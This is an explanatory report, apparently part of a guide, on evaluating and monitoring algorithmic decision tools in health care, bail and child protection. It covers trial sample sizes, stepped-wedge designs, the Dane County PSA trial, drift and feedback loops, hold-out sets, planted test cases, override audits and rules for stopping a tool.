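The Kenyan trial analysed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers, or about 91 per officer. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, so the trial is about as informative as one that randomised 4,900 patients individually (9,347 / 1.9).

If treatment normally fails for 2% of patients, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 1%. It has only about a 25% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%, which would still prevent one failed treatment for every 200 patients. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 41,000 patients and 450 officers.

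Agweyu and colleagues had assumed a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation just under 0.006. With that design effect, a trial would need nearly 39,000 patients to reliably detect a 23% reduction in failures. With a design effect of 1.9, it would need about 49,000. Evaluators should therefore estimate the correlation from the service's own records before setting the sample size. They should also allow for uneven workloads, which raise the design effect further.

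Adding clinicians increases the effective sample much more than adding patients per clinician. If the same 103 clinicians each saw 910 patients, the total number of patients would be ten times larger, but the design effect would rise to about 10 and the effective sample would less than double, to about 9,300. With ten times as many clinicians seeing 91 patients each, the effective sample would be about 49,000.

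Randomising the 16 clinics instead of the officers would have given the trial less statistical power. Each clinic had about 584 patients, so with the same correlation the design effect would be 6.8 and the effective sample size about 1,400. The trial could then have reliably detected a benefit only if the tool prevented about four in five failures.

Randomising by worker is still worthwhile if contamination would otherwise be severe. With a design effect of 1.9, it needs fewer patients than randomising by case once contamination would reduce the tool's measured effect by more than about 27% (1 − 1/√1.9). It can also be better below that level, because extra patients can make up for the precision lost to clustering but don't correct the bias from contamination.

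### Introducing a tool site by site

An agency that wants every site to have the tool can run a stepped-wedge trial, which randomises the order in which sites get it. The protocol *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes one in Brazil. All the participating cities start with doctors reading chest X-rays as usual, then switch to AI-assisted reading at different times. Services may accept this more readily than a trial in which some sites never get the tool.

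The chief danger is mistaking a general trend for an effect of the tool. Suppose four sites adopt a useless tool one after another while failures are falling everywhere for some other reason:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with the tool | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Failure rate at every site | 3.0% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

If each site treats the same number of patients every quarter, the average failure rate is 2.4% with the tool and 2.8% without it. Comparing only these averages would wrongly suggest that the tool reduced failures by 14%, because most of the time with the tool came late in the trial, when failure rates were lower. Comparing sites within the same quarter correctly shows no effect.

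*Cluster-Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* notes that stepped-wedge trials, in which sites start using the tool at different times, usually have more statistical power than trials that keep each site in one group throughout. However, contamination within sites or poor adjustment for time can bias them. The paper considers the design justified when withholding the tool would be unethical. If nobody knows whether the tool works, leaving some sites without it until the end is fair and makes the comparison less prone to bias from changes over time.

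### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

In a field trial of bail decisions, when a judge requires bail, evaluators cannot see how the person would have behaved if released without it. This problem is called selective labels. Kosuke Imai and other researchers developed a way to compare judges' mistakes despite this gap, and applied it to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool used in dozens of US jurisdictions.

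The PSA uses a person's age and criminal history to score two risks from 1 to 6: missing court and new criminal activity. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A local formula turns the scores and the flag into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the choice is between a signature bond (release on a signed promise to return) and cash bail (a deposit the person must pay for release).

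*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the county's trial. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge a printout of the PSA only if the number was even. Only the clerk knew the next number, so prosecutors could not time a charge to get or avoid the tool.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, set out a version of the method that needs fewer assumptions than the original:

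1. Define a mistake by how the person would behave on a signature bond. The judge can wrongly release someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or needlessly require bail from someone who would have behaved well.
2. Count the wrongful releases in each group, which court records show.
3. Work out the change in needless bail from the successful releases. Random assignment means that both groups contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases more of them when the PSA is available, needless bail must have fallen by the same amount.
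4. Decide how bad needless bail is compared with a wrongful release, and add up the changes.

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants:

| | Released, then misconduct | Released, no misconduct | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the tool | 200 | 550 | 250 |
| Judge with the tool | 170 | 530 | 300 |

With the tool, there are 30 fewer wrongful releases and 20 fewer successful ones, so 20 more people must have faced needless bail. Total mistakes fall by ten, although nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail (250 without the tool, 300 with it) would have behaved well. If needless bail is L times as bad as a wrongful release, the change in harm is −30 + 20L, so the tool reduces harm if L is below 1.5 and increases it if L is above 1.5.

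The method assumes that the tool affects defendants' behaviour only through the bail decision. That assumption is doubtful if the tool also changes other conditions of release, such as supervision, which the analysis left out. The method also assumes that seeing the PSA in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another, which is the problem Raji and Liu raise.

The same data can show how the tool might perform alone. Cases where the tool and the judge agree don't affect the comparison between them, because both are right or both are wrong. When the tool recommends bail but the judge releases the person, the outcome is on record. The only unknown outcomes that matter are for people the tool would release but the judge does not. In Dane County, these were 89 of the 943 cases without the PSA (9%), so the range of possible results was narrow enough to be useful.

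The range can be much wider elsewhere. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from a PSA trial in four Utah counties, which randomised by defendant so that people arrested again stayed in the same group. In 52.7% of all cases, judges without the PSA required cash bail where it recommended release. The researchers avoided a wide range by assuming that they had recorded everything that influenced the judges. This assumption is plausible in Utah because the judges decided without a hearing, from files that the researchers obtained.

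The Utah paper also addresses a weakness in the Dane County definition of a mistake, which treats bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime if released without it, even if they would also commit one after posting bail. The newer method distinguishes people whom bail would stop from offending from those who would behave well either way, those who would offend either way, and those who would offend only if bail were set. An agency can then count bail as correct only when it prevents a crime.

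### What the advice changed in Dane County

In this trial, the PSA changed some bail decisions but did not measurably change what happened afterwards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed its recommendations about 70% of the time but did not make significantly fewer mistakes. Most of that agreement would have happened without the PSA. In the interim data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the PSA and 69.9% of cases without it.

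*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which cover hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and two years of follow-up. The largest published change was among people who scored 5 for risk of new criminal activity. With the PSA, 45% of them got a signature bond, compared with 58% without it. Most of the difference came from more people being given bail of $500 or less.

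Across all cases, 28% of people with the PSA and 27% of those without it were involved in new criminal activity, a difference that was not statistically significant. The PSA also did not significantly change violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The PSA may have been poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, since the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. Bail itself may also have had little effect, since they estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If that is true of people who scored 5, requiring bail from 13 more in every 100 would prevent misconduct by fewer than one of them (13 × 0.05 = 0.65). With an effect that small, even perfect compliance with a better tool could not have achieved much.

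Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the PSA alone would have required bail needlessly more often than the judge did. This seems to conflict with the study of bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm beat about 90% of them, but that study compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. In Dane County, the PSA recommended bail in about 36% of cases and the judge required it in about 25%, so the PSA's worse result partly reflects the county's thresholds. A less strict formula using the same scores might have done better. Llama 3, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed, also recommended needless bail more often than the judge on the same cases.

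The county planned to provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the trial's final report (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). Before starting a trial, an agency should decide what it will do while it waits for the results, and which results would lead it to drop the tool.

### Choosing outcomes before the trial starts

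A study's main outcome should not change automatically with the decision the tool is meant to improve. Jailing more defendants will lower new arrests even if judges using the tool choose whom to jail no better than at random, just as more foster placements can lower later reports without making homes safer. Counting days in jail as well, as the Dane County evaluators did, would show the added time defendants spent there.

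Deaths and hospital admissions depend less on the worker's decision but may be too rare to use. In the Kenyan trial, only 31 patients died or went to hospital, far too few to detect a modest difference. Evaluators often add process measures, which record what workers did, such as whether they ordered the right test. These show changes sooner but can be hard to interpret.

Among the patients assessed, officers with AI Consult classified 50% as at risk of diabetes, compared with 54% without it (p = 0.023). The lower rate could mean that officers using the tool missed people who needed testing. Agweyu and colleagues suggest instead that the tool had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes. They may be right, but an explanation offered only after the result is weak evidence. Researchers should state in the protocol which direction would count as an improvement and how they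 would check it.

Measuring override rates takes the same planning. Evaluators should record the tool's recommendation for cases in the comparison group, even though workers there don't see it. As the Dane County figures show, without that record evaluators cannot tell whether the tool influenced workers or they would have agreed with it anyway. Evaluators also need to define partial compliance and decide who will judge whether an override was right, preferably people who do not know how the case turned out.

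Evaluators should also name the few subgroups that matter and give each enough cases. In the early Dane County data, Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women. In the published counts, 84% of women got a signature bond with the PSA and 79% without it. But there were only 400 women, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 points fewer to 12 points more. If a tool has no effect and researchers test ten separate subgroups, they have about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result. Detecting a difference in a tool's effect between two groups of equal size takes about four times as many cases as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

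In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) recommend registering exactly which effect a trial will estimate, including how the analysis will treat overrides. A trial of whether a hospital should adopt an alert, for example, keeps patients in the analysis even if their doctors dismissed the alert. Fosset and colleagues also argue that conventional trials can be too slow, because developers may replace the model before the results arrive. They favour adaptive trials, which can add a new version as another group and drop an old one under rules set in advance. A simpler trial should at least use one version throughout, or record every change and its date.

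### When an agency refuses to randomise

Some agencies will not use a lottery to decide who goes without a tool, but their rules, faults or timetables may still allow a useful comparison. Each of these comparisons depends on an assumption that randomisation would not need.

If software treats cases differently above a certain score, evaluators can compare cases just above the threshold with cases just below it. Suppose staff investigate 65% of families just above the threshold, and 5.4% of the children are later injured. Just below it, staff investigate 50% of families, and 6.0% of the children are later injured. If the threshold affects injuries only through investigations, the 15 extra investigations per 100 families prevented 0.6 injuries, or about four injuries per 100 extra investigations.

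The main threat to validity is that something else changes at the threshold score. A worker might adjust an answer to move a case across the threshold, or the agency might use the same threshold to offer families other services. Even a valid result applies only to cases near the threshold, and it measures the effect of the label or rule rather than the effect of having the tool.

Technical faults can also split cases into comparison groups by accident. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the software could show scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They subtracted the change in afternoon decisions after launch from the change in morning decisions, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes any constant difference between morning and afternoon cases. The main risk is that the two groups also differ in ways that change over time. Evaluators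 can look for this by checking whether decisions in both groups moved in parallel before launch, but the county's timestamps were too unreliable for that check.

Evaluators should compare cases by whether the tool was available, not by whether workers chose to use it. In one of Haim and Vaithianathan's comparisons, children were 3 percentage points less likely to be reported again within two years if the team had used the score. In another, which covered only cases after the tool's launch, they were 5 points more likely to be reported again. Teams may look up a score because a case worries them, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the tool's effect.

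If there is no such fault, evaluators can compare how outcomes change at places that adopt a tool with how they change over the same period at similar places that do not. Suppose failures fall from 5.0% to 4.0% at clinics that get a tool and from 5.2% to 4.7% at clinics that do not. The estimated effect is the difference between the two declines, a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. A before-and-after study of only the clinics with the tool would have given an estimate twice as large.

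The main threat to this comparison is another change that affects only the clinics with the tool. For example, a clinic that buys software may also have a new manager who trains the staff and checks their records. Several years of earlier data can show whether those clinics were already improving faster than the others, but can't rule out a change that happened at the same time as the tool's launch. Allegheny County had this problem when it changed its rules on home visits around the time it introduced its score. An agency can avoid some of the confusion by keeping other rules the same for a few months before and after the launch.

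## How can an organisation tell whether a tool and its users stay reliable?

An organisation has to keep testing both the tool and its users after the tool is introduced. Routine records are not enough, because they can make a tool look inaccurate when it prevents harm and accurate when it prompts needless action. The most informative check is to withhold the tool from a small, random share of cases, where that is safe. The organisation can also test whether workers still catch the tool's mistakes and can manage without it.

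Few organisations have monitored the reliability of a tool and its users in a way others can copy. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 publications that described ways to monitor medical AI. Only nine reported that anyone had tested or used the methods in patient care.

### Why a good trial result can expire

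A trial shows how one version of a tool worked with certain people at a certain time. Later, the population may age, a new disease may spread, or the vendor may update the model. Staff may start recording a diagnosis under a different code, which leaves blank a field that the model relies on. Workers may check the advice less carefully. They may also let it influence them less, as child protection teams in the western US county seem to have done. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiry date, usually unstated.

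Researchers call such changes drift, and it can worsen a tool's performance on one measure but not on another. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The researchers fitted the model to records from 2016 and 2017, then ran it unchanged on records from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by their likelihood of admission, rose slightly from 0.860 to 0.875. But its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.4, which a hospital monitoring only AUROC would have missed.

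Monitoring the data going into the tool is the quickest check and can reveal a blank field within hours. But Andersen and colleagues point out that such changes are a poor guide to whether the predictions have become worse. Checking the predictions against outcomes takes longer because the outcomes arrive late. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that speeds this up by extracting diagnoses from radiology reports with a language model, but the extracted diagnoses can also be wrong.

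Tools built on language models can change for more reasons, including new instructions or a new template for patient notes. Some organisations use a second AI system to grade the first, and *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that the grader can change too. To detect such changes, the paper recommends regularly having the grader regrade a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already judged. It also recommends that clinicians review new cases to check whether the grader still works for current patients.

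Retraining a model on recent records can reduce the errors caused by drift, but it can also make the model worse once staff act on its predictions. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), a model's average calibration error was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 points without any. This was a simulation on past records, so nobody had acted on the predictions.

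### When success looks like failure

Suppose 40 of 100 patients with the same pattern of vital signs will go into shock unless they are treated early. A model correctly gives each of them a 40% risk, and the hospital's software raises an alert for any risk above 20%. Staff respond and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The records show ten cases of shock among 100 alerts, so the model appears to have overstated the risk fourfold.

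If the developers retrain the model only on these records, it will estimate such patients' risk at 10%. The alerts will stop, and the number of patients who go into shock will return to 40.

| Version of the model | Predicted risk | Alert | Patients who go into shock | Risk the next version learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | Yes | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Second | 10% | No | 40 of 100 | 40% |
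| Third | 40% | Yes | 10 of 100 | 10% |

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this problem mathematically, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls the repeated swings "oscillation". Mixing older records into the training data would shrink the swings but not remove the bias.

The records can also make a tool's low-risk predictions look more reliable than they are. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. If staff arrange extra appointments for the riskier patients, those without one are less likely than average to return. Low-risk predictions will therefore seem more accurate when checked only on that group than they would across all patients.

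Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, suggest measuring how often staff follow the tool's advice. If they nearly always do, poor recorded accuracy may be a sign of success, because treatment may have prevented the outcomes the tool predicted. But recorded accuracy would also be poor if the tool had raised false alarms and staff had treated patients who were never in danger.

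### When a score makes its own prediction come true

A tool can instead look more accurate when its score increases the action it was trained to predict. Suppose 35 of every 100 children with the highest score would enter foster care if nobody saw the score. Workers who see it remove those 35 and another ten who would have been safe at home. These ten mistaken removals raise the recorded placement rate, and therefore the tool's positive predictive value, from 35% to 45%. A model retrained on these records will predict 45% for similar children, which may lead to still more removals.

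Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they go without the machine and die. A retrained model then predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improves, the records cannot show that it would now save these patients, because none of them receive it.

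*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after its introduction and still cause harm, and that a fall in its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients, can be a sign that it is helping. An organisation that withdraws tools whenever their AUROC falls could therefore drop a helpful tool and keep a harmful one.

### Withholding the tool from a few cases at random

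An organisation can avoid both problems by hiding the tool's output in randomly chosen cases, known as a hold-out set. The software still calculates a score for these cases, but workers don't see it. Unlike a silent trial before launch, the hold-out continues while workers use the tool in other cases.

Suppose the hospital hides the alert for 100 of its 2,000 high-risk patients each year. About 40% of them go into shock, compared with 10% of the others. The hospital learns that the predicted risk of 40% was right, and that the alert prevents about 30 cases per 100 patients. It can also safely retrain the model on the patients whose alerts were hidden. With only 100 of them, though, the measured risk has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

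Withholding the alert from a hold-out set of patients would lead to about 30 preventable cases of shock a year. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, argue that withholding a sepsis alert would be a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, because the danger is immediate and the patients are too ill to consent freely. They find a hold-out set easier to defend for SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts emergency hospital admission within a year. A family doctor without the score can still assess the patient and offer every treatment, and any harm is likely to be small and slow to appear.

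The choice of which cases to handle without the tool also matters. Random selection gives a representative group, but asking for consent would probably make it less representative. Withholding the tool from whole clinics gives patients of the same clinic the same care, but those clinics may be unusual. Volunteers know what they are giving up, but they may differ from other patients, so a model retrained on their data could be less accurate for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues weigh these drawbacks against those of never updating the model or updating it on distorted records, both of which can also harm patients.

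If an organisation cannot withhold the tool, it can record which treatments people received and estimate what would have happened to them without treatment. This works only if the records include everything important that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Chislett and colleagues doubt that most British health services record enough for this.

### Planted cases with known answers

A hold-out set shows how much difference the tool makes, but not whether workers catch its errors. To check this, an organisation can plant test cases among real ones. Many airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of guns or bombs onto X-rays of real bags. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners at a European airport detected 88% of these images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score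 below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

A radiology department could plant old mammograms with known cancers and have the software leave the cancers unmarked for half of the radiologists. If the radiologists with marks found 85% of the cancers and those without marks found 50%, they would be relying heavily on the software. A second set with marks on healthy tissue would test how often radiologists accept false marks. Planted cases must never cause real action, so a child protection agency would need to stop a fictional referral before anyone visited a family.

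Workers also have to find the test cases believable, because people who can recognise a test may pass it without being good at the real task. Screeners rated 34% of the planted airport images as having a visible flaw or showing an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto bags.

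Planted cases can also make people more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare letter among similar shapes. The students found more real targets when the researchers added planted ones and told them afterwards where each had been. But this mostly helped them find targets that resembled the planted ones. A department that always plants the same kind of error may train staff to look mainly for that kind.

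US airports combine planted images with annual reviews and secret attempts to carry forbidden items through security, according to the congressional auditor GAO. But FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* says that airports' results for the planted images were incomplete in every year GAO examined, partly because the machines could not upload them automatically.

### Auditing overrides in both directions

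Many agencies look closely at an override only after something has gone wrong. These reviews find cases that a worker wrongly closed, but rarely find needless investigations or cases where a worker accepted bad advice.

Suppose workers receive 10,000 recommendations a year, accept 9,000 and override 1,000. If 30% of the overrides and 5% of the acceptances are mistakes, there are 300 mistaken overrides and 450 mistaken acceptances. An audit of overrides alone would miss 60% of the mistakes. Reviewers should draw random samples from four groups of cases: those where the worker accepted advice to act, accepted advice not to act, acted against advice, or did not act despite advice to do so. They should judge each case before they see the tool's score or the outcome.

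The samples also help explain a change in the override rate. If overrides fall from 10% to 4% of recommendations, the tool may have improved or workers may have stopped checking it. A rise in mistakes among accepted recommendations would suggest that workers have stopped checking.

### Charting each worker's results

A cumulative-sum chart can show whether one worker's results are getting worse. For example, a doctor might have found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients before the hospital introduced a detection tool. The hospital could use the chart to check whether the doctor's rate without the tool falls to 22.4%, matching the decline in the Polish study.

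The chart starts at zero and covers only examinations without the tool. It adds one point when the doctor finds no adenoma and subtracts three when the doctor finds one, but never drops below zero. These weights roughly follow the standard formula for telling the two rates apart. The average change per examination, ignoring the floor at zero, is:

at the old rate: 0.716 − (3 × 0.284) = −0.14 points

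at the lower rate: 0.776 − (3 × 0.224) = +0.10 points

If the hospital investigates when the score reaches 40, it will detect the lower rate after about 270 examinations on average, which is more than a year for a doctor who performs 200 unaided examinations a year. A drop to 15% would usually show within about 100 examinations. A doctor whose rate has not changed will set off a false alarm about once every 2,800 examinations.

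A hospital with 20 such doctors should expect one or two false alarms a year, so an alarm is a reason to look at the doctor's patients and workload before drawing conclusions. The starting rate also has to be reliable. A rate based on only 100 examinations has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is larger than the decline the hospital is looking for.

An organisation can use similar charts to monitor the tool. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) adapts them to models whose predictions change treatment. The method limits false alarms even if the model or clinicians' use of it changes, but it depends on assumptions about how clinicians choose whom to treat.

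### How many cases can reveal a loss of skill?

A department that compares its doctors' unaided work in two periods needs far more examinations, because both rates are uncertain. The usual formula for the number in each period is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the earlier rate, p₂ is the later one and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With rates of 28.4% and 22.4%, n is about 825.

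| What the department wants to detect | Cases in each period |
|---|---|
| A fall from 28.4% to 22.4% | 825 |
| The same fall, with a design effect of 1.5 for clustering by doctor | 1,240 |
| The same fall relative to doctors who never had the tool, before allowing for clustering | 1,650 in each group |
| A fall by half, from 28.4% to 14.2% | 130 |
| The first fall, tested on recordings that all contain an adenoma | 110 |

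Two doctors who each perform 200 unaided examinations a year would need about two years to collect enough data for each period, even for the first comparison. A small department therefore has to pool its data with other departments or test its doctors in simulation.

A test using recordings needs fewer cases because every recording can contain an adenoma. Suppose 35.5% of patients have one. Doctors who find an adenoma in 80% of these patients will have a detection rate of 28.4%, and doctors who find one in 63% will have a rate of 22.4%. A test using only recordings with adenomas measures the fall from 80% to 63% directly. The department should still include some recordings without adenomas, so that doctors can't assume there is always one to find, and should use new recordings each time.

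Testing doctors on recordings does not measure how well they move the camera, and they may concentrate harder during a test than with patients. So if they do as well as ever on recordings but worse with patients when the tool is off, they have probably become less attentive rather than less able.

### Outage drills

An outage drill tests whether a whole service can work without the tool. It may reveal that nobody can find the paper forms, or that a child protection team has no quick way to look up a family's history. It can also show whether staff notice that the tool has stopped. A hospital can reduce the risk of a failure going unnoticed by creating an invented patient record that should always trigger an alert and running it through the software each morning.

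The first drills are best run in simulation or on a quiet shift with extra staff. A surprise drill better tests whether people notice a failure, but is hard to justify if real patients depend on the alert. Drills are too short to measure a modest loss of skill. A department that performs 20 colonoscopies a day would have to switch its software off for about 41 working days to collect 825 examinations.

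### Who should see workers' results?

Testing workers with hidden cases involves some deception, and they may reasonably fear for their jobs. An employer can reduce both problems by telling staff that the tests exist, agreeing the rules with their representatives and explaining what happens after a poor result. Otherwise workers may resist, as some police officers did by manipulating the data in predictive software.

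It is also unfair to discipline workers based on small tests. Suppose 100 equally skilled screeners each detect 88% of planted images in the long run. Each sees 20 a month and must detect at least 16. About eight of them will fail each month by chance, and nearly two-thirds will fail at least once in a year.

A sensible arrangement is for workers to see their own results promptly, for a coach to see each worker's results by name, and for managers and the public to see only totals for each site. The vendor should get details of the cases the tool got wrong, without workers' names. Confidentiality has limits, because patients and clients need protection from a worker who repeatedly misses serious problems. Giving workers extra training and then a new test, as airports do, is fairer than punishing them immediately. But if most workers accept the same bad recommendation, the organisation should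 change the tool or the way it presents advice.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

An organisation that decides what counts as failure only after seeing bad results will be tempted to explain them away. Feng and colleagues describe three possible standards: a tool's predictive values stay above a set level on average, they stay above it in each named group, or its predictions are not too extreme for any group, named or not. Stricter standards can reveal problems sooner, but they may also raise an alarm over a tiny group or a fault that was there from the start.

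Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a tool for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the tool's bias, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). They measured bias by the share of all applicants in each group whom the tool wrongly flagged. The first version wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. After the team reweighted the training cases, most of that gap disappeared in tests.

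Amsterdam tried the tool on live applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that bias had returned in the opposite direction. The tool wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations mostly increased and were hardly more likely to be warranted. The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, reports fewer false positives and an inconclusive test for bias. The tool screened every application in place of caseworkers, so the pilot had no comparison group that could settle the disagreement.

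In November 2023 the responsible alderman stopped the project because the city could not be certain it would prevent unintended discrimination. The council agreed in April 2024. The city enforced its condition even though it believed the tool worked better than the old method. But no pilot can provide certainty, and the old method was also biased. Earlier tests had found that caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

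A better rule would state how large a difference between groups is acceptable and what happens if the data are inconclusive. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 30 of 500 people in one group and 25 of 500 in another. The gap is one percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −1.8 to 3.8. A rule that stops a tool only for a statistically significant gap would keep this one, and a small agency with little data might never stop any tool under that rule. A rule that requires certainty that there is no gap would reject every tool. A rule that allows a tool as long as the data exclude a gap of four points would keep this one, and people could debate the four-point limit beforehand.

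For a risk score used by family doctors, a health service might adopt rules like these, with thresholds chosen for illustration:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The daily test record produces the wrong score or none | Tell staff at once and switch to the backup procedure |
| A vendor update changes more than 2 of 200 fixed test cases | Keep the old version until clinicians have reviewed the changes |
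| Doctors accept more than 30% of planted wrong advice in two successive quarters | Pause the tool and change the training or the display |
| After a year, comparison with the hold-out set rules out the smallest worthwhile benefit | Withdraw the tool |

A fall in recorded accuracy should prompt a check against the hold-out set. It is not on the list because a successful tool can cause such a fall. The health service should also name the person who will apply the rules, preferably someone who did not choose or buy the tool.
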